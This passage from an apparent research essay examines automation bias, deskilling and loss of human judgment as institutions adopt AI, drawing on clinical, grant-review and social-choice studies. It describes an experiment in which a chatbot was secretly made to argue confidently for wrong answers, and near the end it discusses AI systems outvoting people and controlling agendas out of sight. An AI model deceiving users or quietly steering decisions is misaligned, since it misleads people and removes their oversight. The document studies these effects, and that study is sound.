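The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automated cockpits in the 1990s, distinguished two mistakes that automation bias produces. An official makes an error of commission if a mistaken score of 7 leads her to visit a family that didn't need a visit. She makes an error of omission if a mistaken score of 2 leads her to skim the teacher's report and miss that the child is hungry. Errors of omission are harder to discover, because people rarely look again at a closed file.

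*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews evidence that AI errors can mislead clinicians. People reading mammograms became much less accurate when an AI system made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, a model's bad advice misled doctors who had been trained in AI literacy. Sánchez warns that the evidence comes from single studies or weak designs, so it can't establish how large these effects are or how long they last.

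Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for a strong form of deference, adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where someone hands over one step but keeps control of the problem. Their three experiments gave a total of 1,372 participants puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the solver has to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5.

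In the first experiment, 121 people attempted puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the others. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about four times in five. They also felt more confident than the people working alone, even though roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

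The four-in-five figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure, because access to the chatbot was assigned at random. But that drop includes the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot made no difference on those, it lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people consulted it.

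Incentives helped people reject wrong answers in the third experiment, where some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20 percent in the control group. But they solved only 45.5 percent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, while people with the same incentives were right 64.2 percent of the time when they had to solve a puzzle without it.

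Following the chatbot may have been reasonable. Good chatbots solve most short puzzles correctly, and participants had no reason at first to expect sabotage. Someone who is right 46 percent of the time alone and believes the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time should nearly always follow it. An institution therefore needs to know how often its own tool is wrong before it can call staff deference a mistake.

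### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore advice they should take. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) calls this under-reliance, and uses over-reliance for following an AI system when it is wrong. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases, while doctors without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent. Doctors would probably have done much better by copying its answers, although the researchers may have been better than the doctors at prompting it.

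*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, identifies one cause of under-reliance. In its experiments, people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. An official who remembers that the score was badly wrong about one family may distrust it for years, even if she has forgotten worse mistakes of her own.

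Other experiments find that people treat an algorithm much as they treat a human adviser. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction about the teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with a sign from another source that the prediction might be wrong. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the third were civil servants. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three. This is evidence that people do not defer to machines in particular, but the participants may have trusted both advisers too much.

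In the second experiment, participants did show selective adherence, meaning they followed advice when it fit their prejudices. They were more likely to accept a prediction that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. The officials may also have guessed what the experiment was about.

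Selective adherence makes override rates even less useful as a sign of independent judgment. Suppose an official accepts high scores for families she already distrusts and overrides them for families that resemble her own. Her override rate might suggest that she thinks for herself, but she follows the score only when it supports what she already wanted to do.

### When a score changes the trade-off

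Most experiments on deference test whether people predict accurately, but Ben Green and Yiling Chen also studied how a score affects people's values. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked 554 people online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score did, and could not judge the score's accuracy or their own. Seeing the score also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

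Their later experiment, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), bears more directly on value judgment. Green and Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make decisions about bail and government loans, and measured separately how risky participants thought a case was and how much that risk affected their decision. In the loan cases, people who saw a risk score became more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 percent. In the bail cases, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percent.

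Suppose two people both think an applicant has a 30 percent chance of failing to repay. One has seen a score and refuses the loan, while the other has not seen it and grants the loan. They agree on the prediction but apply different thresholds. In terms of the formula F/(F + M), the score has changed how bad one error seems relative to the other, though it contains no information about that. Perhaps a precise figure for risk made the applicant's need, which had no figure, easier to neglect. The effects were modest and the participants were not officials, but the result shows that a tool can shift a value judgment even when it supplies only a prediction.

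A language model can do this more directly, because it can weigh the considerations itself. Karin Schwartz, a judge, describes the danger in *The art of judging in the era of AI* (2026). Suppose the law lists several factors and lets the judge decide how much each one matters. A model summarizes them accurately and recommends a result that the law permits. Its analysis may be so coherent that the judge doesn't notice she could equally have reached other results. Schwartz calls this "discretion flattening" and writes of such a case that "the weighing was the judging." It can happen even when the model makes no mistake.

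Schwartz anticipates the reply that a forceful legal brief can have the same effect. She answers that people tend to trust analysis more when it comes from a machine, and cites supporting experiments from 2019. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found evidence against this, so her answer is uncertain. A better answer may be that a judge who reads a forceful brief usually has the other side's brief too, whereas a model's memo may come without an opposing argument.

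### Colonoscopies without the software

The best-known evidence of erosion comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centers that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so any decline was in a skill they had already developed.

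However, more than the software changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking, which the study could not check. But the decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The second period also had a higher share of men, who have more adenomas on average, so that change should have raised the detection rate.

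With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below the original 28.4 percent. If the doctors had kept their skill and the patients had been similar, the software should have raised the rate. The doctors may have become so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or these patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The difference could also be due to chance once the analysis adjusts for other factors.

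Some of the decline may be regression to the mean. A center with an unusually high detection rate has probably been a little lucky, so its rate is likely to fall later. The center with the highest initial rate, 39.7 percent, fell by 12.1 percentage points, while the two that started at about 22 percent fell less. Similarly, the five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, and the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. The women's high starting rate seems a more plausible reason for their larger drop than AI harming their skills so much more than the men's.

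Two later studies did not find the same effect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined a Japanese center that installed such software in half of its rooms. Over three years and 4,712 patients, detection in the other rooms did not decline, and the doctors who were best at the start improved.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimeters, which the doctors measured by eye, instead of adenomas confirmed in a laboratory.

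| Share of patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it, but the study doesn't rule out a decline. The experienced doctors' confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, which is nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software had not improved these doctors' results. Some doctors in the study found its sound signal disturbing, and doctors who pay little attention to the software are less likely to come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit from it, but they were still learning, so their general progress could have hidden some loss of skill. A few of them also performed very few colonoscopies after the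 software was gone.

Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile their findings with the Polish ones. The Polish doctors used the software on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The harm may therefore be a temporary lapse of attention that fades as doctors get used to working without the software. An institution can repair such a lapse much more easily than a lost skill. This explanation fits the Japanese results less well, because that center also used the software for only some patients, yet unaided detection held up.

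### Skills that people never acquired

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from learning something new. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they were supposed to have learned during the task, the engineers with the assistant scored 50 percent on average and the others scored 67 percent. Those with the assistant did especially badly at diagnosing errors in code. Their lower scores show that they learned less from the task, not that they lost a skill they already had.

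Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after about 15 minutes of working with AI. In their second experiment, 585 people practiced fraction problems, some of them with a chatbot that already had the solutions. Everyone then tried three problems alone. Those who had used the chatbot solved 71 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the others.

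How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. About 61 percent of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as the group that never had a chatbot. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect motivation, although the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

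In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot also skipped more of the final problems once they lost access to it, 20 percent compared with 11 percent for the others. In the second, the figures were 10 and 7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants got the same payment whether or not they solved anything, so they had less reason to persist than an official who has to answer for a child's safety.

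People who have stopped learning may go unnoticed because their work still looks good. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles better with AI than they later did alone, so their assisted results overstated their ability. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if only one of them has learned from it. Yao found signs that supervised contests where AI is forbidden can reveal which one has. A child-welfare office has no equivalent contest, so if two new caseworkers see the same score and write equally sensible notes, their manager may not learn which of them understands the cases.

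### Accountants and pilots

Years of reliance can also erode existing skills. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team of a group of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This case fits the report's definition of erosion better than the Polish colonoscopies do, but one group of accountants can't show how common such erosion is.

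Airline pilots who fly with automation seem to keep their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practiced, but some struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display, work out the next navigation step, or recognize that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

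Casner and colleagues had no record of the same pilots' performance years earlier, so they could not prove a decline. But their results suggest that people may keep a well-practiced physical skill for a long time, while reasoning about a situation depends on staying mentally involved in it. If caseworkers are similar, a caseworker who relies on scores might still interview a mother well but become worse at judging from the interview what is happening in the home.

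### Is moral judgment a skill that people can lose?

Almost all of these tasks have right answers, so evidence about polyps and fractions may not apply to value judgments, which often have none.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor gives reasons to expect a similar loss in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Judging well in moral matters takes skill, such as noticing that someone is ashamed or seeing which of two duties matters more in this case. Good intentions and a list of rules are not enough.
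2. People develop these skills through long practice in situations that call for them.
3. Some technologies take over the activities in which people used to get this practice, or change them so that they no longer provide it.
4. Nothing else provides enough practice of the right kind.

Therefore, people's moral skills will weaken, or newcomers will never develop them.

Vallor's examples include automated weapons and robots that look after the sick or elderly. A son who cares for his father learns when to insist on a bath and when to respect a refusal. If a robot provides all the care, the father may be clean and safe, but the son will not learn this. Vallor thinks such losses are avoidable, and she argues that technology could also help people improve their moral skills.

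The first premise is plausible and resembles Wood and Rebera's view that good judgment involves seeing what matters in a particular situation. The second is less certain, because practice improves a skill mainly when people find out how they did. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who disagreed about much else, agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the expert works in a fairly predictable environment and has had a chance to learn its patterns. A doctor can check a diagnosis against a biopsy result, but an official who closes a file may never hear of the family again. Even if she does, she will not learn from the news whether she gave the right weight to their privacy.

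An official can still learn from a colleague who disagrees with her, a family's complaint, or a successful appeal against her decision. If she decides alone and never has to explain herself, she may only become more confident in her prejudices. The Dutch official had plenty of practice and still judged a student by his car. So an institution that stops making a judgment loses something valuable only if its staff were learning from making it.

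The third premise holds for only some offices. The Dutch clerks who typed in students' forms had lost nearly all opportunity to weigh a student's circumstances, but the Allegheny call workers still heard each allegation and decided what to do.

A critic could reject the fourth premise because people also make moral judgments outside work. A caseworker who follows a score all day still has to decide how strict to be with her own children and whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, so she is unlikely to lose her sense of right and wrong. But the skills most at risk are those that people practice only at work, such as anticipating how a frightened parent will react to an official at the door, or judging how much neglect a child can endure before a visit is worth the distress.

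Direct tests of Vallor's argument seem to be rare. Green and Chen measured a change in people's trade-offs, but only while people could see a score. Federal judges rejected the sentencing grid soon after it became advisory, which counts against a complete loss of judgment, but they had never stopped calculating its ranges. Even in medicine, where performance is easier to measure, only one of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review, the Polish one, tested doctors without AI after they had got used to it.

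Institutions also miss chances to learn from tools they abandon. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) discusses a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The company dropped it after finding that it penalized women. Recruiters had looked at its ratings for some time, so someone could have studied how they judged applicants afterwards. Frimpong notes that no independently verified account describes what happened to their judgment. Reporters explained the tool's bias in detail but wrote almost nothing about the people who had used it.

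### How to test for erosion of value judgment

A county introducing a risk score could test whether using it weakens caseworkers' ability to judge cases without it. The county would randomly choose half of its caseworkers to use the score for a year while the others continued without it. Before and after that year, both groups would judge the same kind of written cases with no score. The first round is needed because the groups may differ from the start. Newly hired caseworkers would need a separate analysis.

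Since the cases would have no agreed answers, researchers couldn't simply count correct decisions. They could measure four other things.

The range of considerations a caseworker notices is the easiest part of judgment to measure. A file might mention that a grandmother lives next door, that an earlier visit terrified the child, and that the family's benefits have just stopped. Researchers would ask the caseworker what matters in the case and count how many of these facts she mentions. An experienced caseworker may leave out trivial facts on purpose, so a panel should agree beforehand on which facts are important.

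The next measure is the quality of a caseworker's reasons. Readers who did not know which group she belonged to would grade her written explanation on whether she had understood and answered the best argument against her decision. They would not need to agree with the decision, so two caseworkers who reached opposite conclusions could both get high marks.

Consistency is a third measure. Researchers could include pairs of cases that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the family's surname. They could also ask each caseworker for her own risk estimate as well as her decision. If she would visit a family she puts at 10 percent risk but not one she puts at 40 percent, she should be able to name a difference between the families that justifies this.

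The last is willingness to dissent. In some files, a supervisor's recommendation would conflict with the county's stated priorities, and in others it would be sound. A caseworker with good judgment should object more often to the first kind. Counting objections alone would reward people who object to everything.

None of these measures is enough alone. A caseworker can be perfectly consistent by visiting every family, and another may write fluent explanations but have stopped looking at the facts. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), a quick measure of reflective reasoning in morally charged decisions, might be a useful addition, though someone can reflect carefully and still overlook the grandmother.

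Such a study could be fairly small. If caseworkers mention six important considerations per case on average, with a standard deviation of two, about 64 people in each group would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting an average drop of one. The study would need more people if caseworkers in the same office influence one another, as they probably do.

Institutions' existing records are a poor substitute for testing whether people can still judge without a score. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) observes that large datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of what anyone learned, while the experiments that do measure learning have had at most about a thousand participants. Records of value judgments are probably even less informative. A county's database may show that an official closed a file, but not what she noticed in it or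 how she would have answered a colleague who thought a visit was needed.

### Can freed time build judgment?

A defender of these tools can accept that people lose some skills but argue that they gain better ones. If software handles the clear cases, officials have more time for the difficult ones, where value judgment matters most. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgment as a finite resource. On that view, an official who has spent the morning on 40 routine files has less judgment left for a family whose case is hard, and a tool that sorts the routine files could improve her decision in that case.

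Software development provides some support for this. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers how AI had expanded the work they could do. About 45 percent described doing familiar work faster, 37 percent described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12 percent described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents. Some had to spell out standards they had previously applied without thinking, so that the AI could follow them. An official who had to explain to a language model when a hungry child needs a visit might likewise understand her own values better.

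But these are developers' own accounts, which may not be reliable, since Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they used a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Choudhuri also treats growth in judgment as only one possible path. And developers can run a program to see whether it works, whereas officials get no such correction.

The reply also depends on what an institution does with the time it saves. A county could let its caseworkers spend an extra hour with each difficult family and discuss the case with colleagues afterwards. They would get more of the practice that Vallor considers necessary, and more of the criticism that makes practice useful. But the county could also employ fewer caseworkers and give each more families.

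People usually learn on easy cases, where they can compare their reasoning with an answer that experienced colleagues agree on. If software handles all the easy cases, a new caseworker's first real decision may be one that even experienced colleagues disagree about.

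## Whether AI outputs affect institutions as earlier numbers did

Most of the institutions described so far relied on a formula fixed in advance, such as a benefit-cost ratio, a sentencing grid or a points form for the unemployed. The argument's third premise is that AI outputs affect institutions as these formulas did, or more strongly. If that premise is wrong, the history of the Army engineers is weak evidence about an office that uses a language model.

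Statistical risk scores are an easy case, because they are formulas too. Language models differ more from earlier numbers.

### Five points of comparison

People can share a language model's grade as easily as any older number. A funder can put a score of 7 out of 10 in a spreadsheet and send it to people who have never seen the application, just as the Corps could send a ratio to Congress.

The grade is much less repeatable, though. A model can score the same text differently each time, so in their study of UK grant applications, Thelwall, Yusuf and colleagues put each application to the main models ten times with varied wording and averaged the results. For one set of 282 applications, the best model's average score also depended on the instructions, at 4.82 with long ones and 4.41 with short ones. A funder with a cutoff of 4.6 would keep the average application under the long instructions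 and reject it under the short ones. If Porter is right that numbers get their authority from being the same whoever calculates them, this should weaken the grade's authority, since a disappointed applicant can run the text again and publish a better result.

Language models also offer less protection from blame, at least for now. Kentucky's bail judges could point to the legislature that had made the recommendation, but CRANE drew protests when it used AI to reject proposals. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British research funder, already has some protection because it largely leaves decisions to the academics it selects as reviewers and panel members. Thelwall and colleagues point out that if models replaced the reviewers, responsibility would shift to the funding councils. UKRI would then be more exposed to blame, although an individual reviewer might feel safer if her score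 matched the model's.

The fourth difference is cost. The Corps had to recruit economists to produce its numbers, whereas a model can grade an application in seconds. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, considers what institutions might do if evaluation became very cheap. Jev is a model that TypeSafe AI announced in September 2026 for making quick, structured decisions inside other software. The company named it after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who argued that using coal more efficiently could increase total coal use. Similarly, institutions might evaluate more as evaluation gets cheaper. A firm that used to check 10 percent of its transactions could check them all, and a funder could score proposals on 20 criteria instead of 3. Hill presents this as a hypothesis, which would fail if preparing the evidence and handling exceptions cost far more than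 running the model.

Research funders have good reason to want faster evaluation. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review*, applications to UKRI rose by more than 80 percent in seven years while the number of grants it funded halved. By 2031, UKRI wants to at least halve the time it takes to process grants.

AI can also do more of the evaluation than earlier numbers did. A risk score usually leaves the choice of F and M to the user, but a language model can weigh the two errors, recommend a decision and give reasons. Hill distinguishes between evaluating something against a criterion, judging which criteria matter, and authorizing the institution to act. A model might correctly find that a proposal meets every criterion in the funder's guidance even though the guidance omits something important. But nothing technical prevents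 a funder from also asking the model which criteria to use, so these tasks will stay separate only if the funder wants them to.

### Reading what older numbers left out

The best reason to doubt the third premise is that language models can read large amounts of text. Institutions had to leave context out of older numbers because, as Nguyen observed, an admissions office can average letter grades but cannot add up a thousand pages of professors' comments. A model could read all those pages and find every applicant described as unusually patient with difficult people. If institutions reduced people to numbers mainly because nobody had time to read about them, they now have less reason to do so.

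The distrust Porter describes would remain, though. A funder that has read everything still has to rank its applications, and losing applicants will still want proof that it treated them fairly. The funder will probably ask the model for a grade, which will again leave out most of the context.

Models may also make poor use of the context they are given. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), Thelwall and colleagues compare models' scores with experts' scores for Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The highest correlation, 0.33, came from a model given only titles and summaries. The same model's correlation fell to 0.24 when it was given the full texts. The study covered only 142 applications, which the researchers had to scan and translate, so the drop may be due to chance or to errors in the text. Still, the results give no sign that the full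 texts brought the model's scores closer to the experts'. Newer models may make better use of full texts.

Models' scores vary less than people's. For the largest set of applications that Thelwall and colleagues studied, the standard deviation was 0.83 for reviewers' scores and 0.25 for the best model's, though averaging ten runs probably explains part of the gap. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, and an AI system assessed the same reviews. For criticisms of one paper, the system seemed to treat reproducibility as important from early on. It then repeatedly rated such concerns as significant, while the experts considered them marginal or insignificant.

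Some models also give higher scores to a particular style. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave human-written and AI-written proposals about the same average score, but AI reviewers rated the AI-written ones about a point higher. The gap was especially large for clarity and structure. Only four people reviewed the proposals, and they often disagreed. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a much smaller advantage, 0.13 points, for proposals that people had written with AI when GPT-4.1 graded them. The human panel gave these proposals little or no advantage.

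If funders used such models, applicants would have good reason to write with AI too, and their proposals might become more alike. The consultancy Technopolis Group worries that small firms and inexperienced applicants would lose out to those who can afford polished prose. It acknowledges that fluent writing also impresses human reviewers, but a model could apply the same preference to every application in the country.

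This kind of standardization would be harder to notice than the older kind. Once the Panoptykon Foundation had obtained Poland's scoring rules, anyone could see how many points each answer earned, but a language model has no such table to publish. Using several models might not help much. Hill cites a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes, because they often made the same mistakes. Outsiders could still test a model by changing one detail at a time in an imaginary application, much as Sarah Meredith tested Britain's liver score. But they would need access to the model and some idea of what to change.

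An institution can avoid some of these problems by asking the model for something other than a grade, such as a list of what is unusual about each application. A funder that did this would use the model to preserve context, so the effects of earlier numbers on institutions would be a poor guide to the result.

### A funding panel that receives graded applications

UKRI's panels already work with numbers. In the competitions that Thelwall and colleagues studied, outside reviewers scored each application from 1 to 6, and those with low averages usually went no further. Panel members read the reviewers' scores and comments, gave preliminary scores, and met to agree on a ranking without knowing how many applications would be funded.

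Suppose a funder receives 100 applications and has money for 15. A model grades them all, the funder rejects the lower half, and the panel receives the other 50 with a grade and a written critique for each.

Whoever wrote the model's instructions has already made value judgments. UKRI sometimes announces that it particularly welcomes applications on a certain topic. The researchers left such announcements out of their instructions because they did not know whether reviewers had noticed them or how much weight reviewers would have given them. That was sensible for a study, but a funder that did the same would give the topic no preference in the first cut, and the panel might never learn of the omission.

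The panel also has no say over the 50 applications it never sees. Suppose the model's scores have a correlation of about 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, as the best model's did in the study. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 5 of the 15 applications that reviewers would have rated highest will be in the rejected half. Rejecting half at random would lose 7 or 8 of them. A better model would lose fewer, and the reviewers' favorites are not necessarily the best proposals. López-Verdeguer and Carbonell Cortés describe a more cautious method that the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has tried. Its algorithm suggests removing weak proposals, but a person oversees the removals.

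Panel members still score the remaining 50 applications themselves, but the model's output may influence their scores. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a tiny trial of something similar. Four people who received the same AI-written critique of a submission to a machine-learning conference rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are close, at 5.25 and 5.75, but the ratings from people who received the critique vary much less. With only four people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

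If the effect is real, it would matter most when the panel meets. Members who see a 3 and an 8 for the same proposal will probably ask why, and may discover that they disagree about what kind of research deserves public money. They have little reason to start that discussion when the scores are three 5s and a 6.

A second model would not be a reliable check on the first. In the same trial, the AI gave its own critique an 8 and found nothing wrong with it, but flagged several problems in people's critiques. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seeing an earlier grade affects the grade a model gives, even when the researchers chose the earlier one at random.

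The panel can still ignore a foolish critique, fund a risky idea, balance qualitative and quantitative research, and rank proposals near the cutoff. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that human experts may be more open to work on an emerging problem, such as a new virus, than models are. But the panel can support such a proposal only if the proposal passes the first cut.

Advance grades might also narrow the questions the panel asks. Hill suggests that people who receive scored work may spend their time interpreting or disputing the scores, so that the machine's criteria structure the discussion. Panel members might argue about whether a proposal deserves a 6 for its methods and never ask whether the patients affected would want the research. Hill also sees a possible benefit, since scores could direct attention to unusual cases, and he treats the overall effect as an open question. He proposes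 experiments that compare people's judgments before and after they see a machine's score, with some scores based on a bad criterion. Panel members who were still exercising value judgment would object to the criterion as well as the score.

UKRI plans to compare people's decisions on past applications with what AI would have concluded. This will not answer Hill's question, because those people had not seen the AI's conclusions. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes an Open University project that is testing AI in four roles: rejecting weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining other reviews, and scoring individual criteria. Funders are still cautious about giving AI larger roles. Technopolis Group found no robust evidence, in any of the major cases it reviewed, that a funder had fully delegated the final assessment of merit to AI.

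Keeping AI out would not preserve the old system, though, because applicants use it too. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* quotes a researcher named Rees, who thinks AI is making it harder for panels to claim they can distinguish excellent ideas from good ones.

### Will institutions lose judgment or value it more?

Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to destroy institutions, for three reasons. It erodes expertise, because staff who hand their work to a machine stop practicing it and have less to teach their successors. It removes the moments in a decision when someone might stop to think or object. It also isolates people, who get used to an agreeable machine and become worse at handling disagreements with colleagues.

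The second reason bears most directly on value judgment. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting a false alarm of an American missile launch. If a machine had done his job, nobody could have disobeyed. But a simple automatic alarm could also have replaced Petrov, so his case is an argument against automation in general and does not show that AI is worse than earlier tools.

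Hartzog and Silbey concede in a footnote that AI may shift judgment rather than replace it, for example from healthcare experts to programmers. That possibility weakens their conclusion unless the programmers judge badly or are accountable to no one. Their claim that AI rarely produces original ideas is out of date, but their point about people like Petrov does not depend on it.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, responds by asking what AI is being compared with. In the abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that the comparison seems to be with institutions as they ought to work, and that real courts and universities often fall short. For example, someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. The same question applies to grant review, where the correlation between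 reviewers is 0.24, so an applicant's chances already depend heavily on who reads the proposal.

However, a fair comparison should include an institution's ability to notice its mistakes. Oregon's commission produced a bad first list and then corrected it. If AI produced better first lists but left nobody able to reject one, comparing only the lists would miss that loss. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point, but he agrees that institutions were in trouble before AI, which he compares to an accelerant on a house already burning.

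Šucha's essay in Social Europe explains how an institution could lose its judgment without anyone intending it. He argues that a ministry or court consists of judgment accumulated over decades in people and their relationships. Much of this knowledge is hard to write down. An experienced official may sense which line in a budget hides a problem without being able to say how. In a UK government trial, an AI assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day each. Šucha expects managers to respond to such savings by cutting junior jobs, because AI can most easily match junior staff's work, even though people learn to judge in those jobs.

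AI could affect institutions more strongly than earlier numbers did because it can reach more of their work. The sentencing grid changed one kind of decision, but dozens of AI tools can be used in every part of an office's work, and each may look harmless on its own.

Šucha is right that measures of output cannot reveal the loss, since the briefings keep arriving on time, but steady output isn't evidence of a loss either. Some of the knowledge he wants to protect also isn't value judgment. For example, knowing which argument will persuade a particular minister mostly means predicting how the minister will react, and an office could do this very well while rarely asking what it should recommend.

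Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are more optimistic. They think judgment becomes more valuable when predictions cost less to produce, because a prediction is of little use to someone who does not know how much each possible outcome matters. If a county can estimate the risk for 10,000 families instead of 100, its choice of F and M affects many more decisions, so a sensible county would invest in people who can make that choice well.

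But a skill can become more valuable because fewer people have it, so judgment can gain value while it erodes. Employers also have less reason to pay for good judgment if bad judgment mainly harms other people, as it harms families when a county makes needless visits. The argument also concerns prediction becoming easier, whereas Lovén thinks that selecting and ranking are becoming easier as well. Hill sees no contradiction between these views, since a criterion can be easy to apply even when it is hard to know whether it is the right one.

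### RAND's model of lost agency

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure how much decision-making power people have lost to AI. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, and centers on decisive coalitions. In the usual definition, a coalition is decisive if the group always chooses what the coalition's members agree on, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive.

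In a panel of five that decides by majority vote, any three members are enough to decide, so there are ten possible three-member coalitions. If AI systems take over two of the votes, only one of those coalitions is entirely human. If AI systems take a third vote, the two remaining people cannot decide anything on their own, and the three AI systems can outvote them whenever the systems agree with each other.

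The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. People can lose power when an institution removes them from decisions or gives AI systems a say, or when AI systems control the agenda. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control as practically invisible. On the funding panel, for example, people may hold all five votes, but they cannot fund an application that the AI system has already removed.

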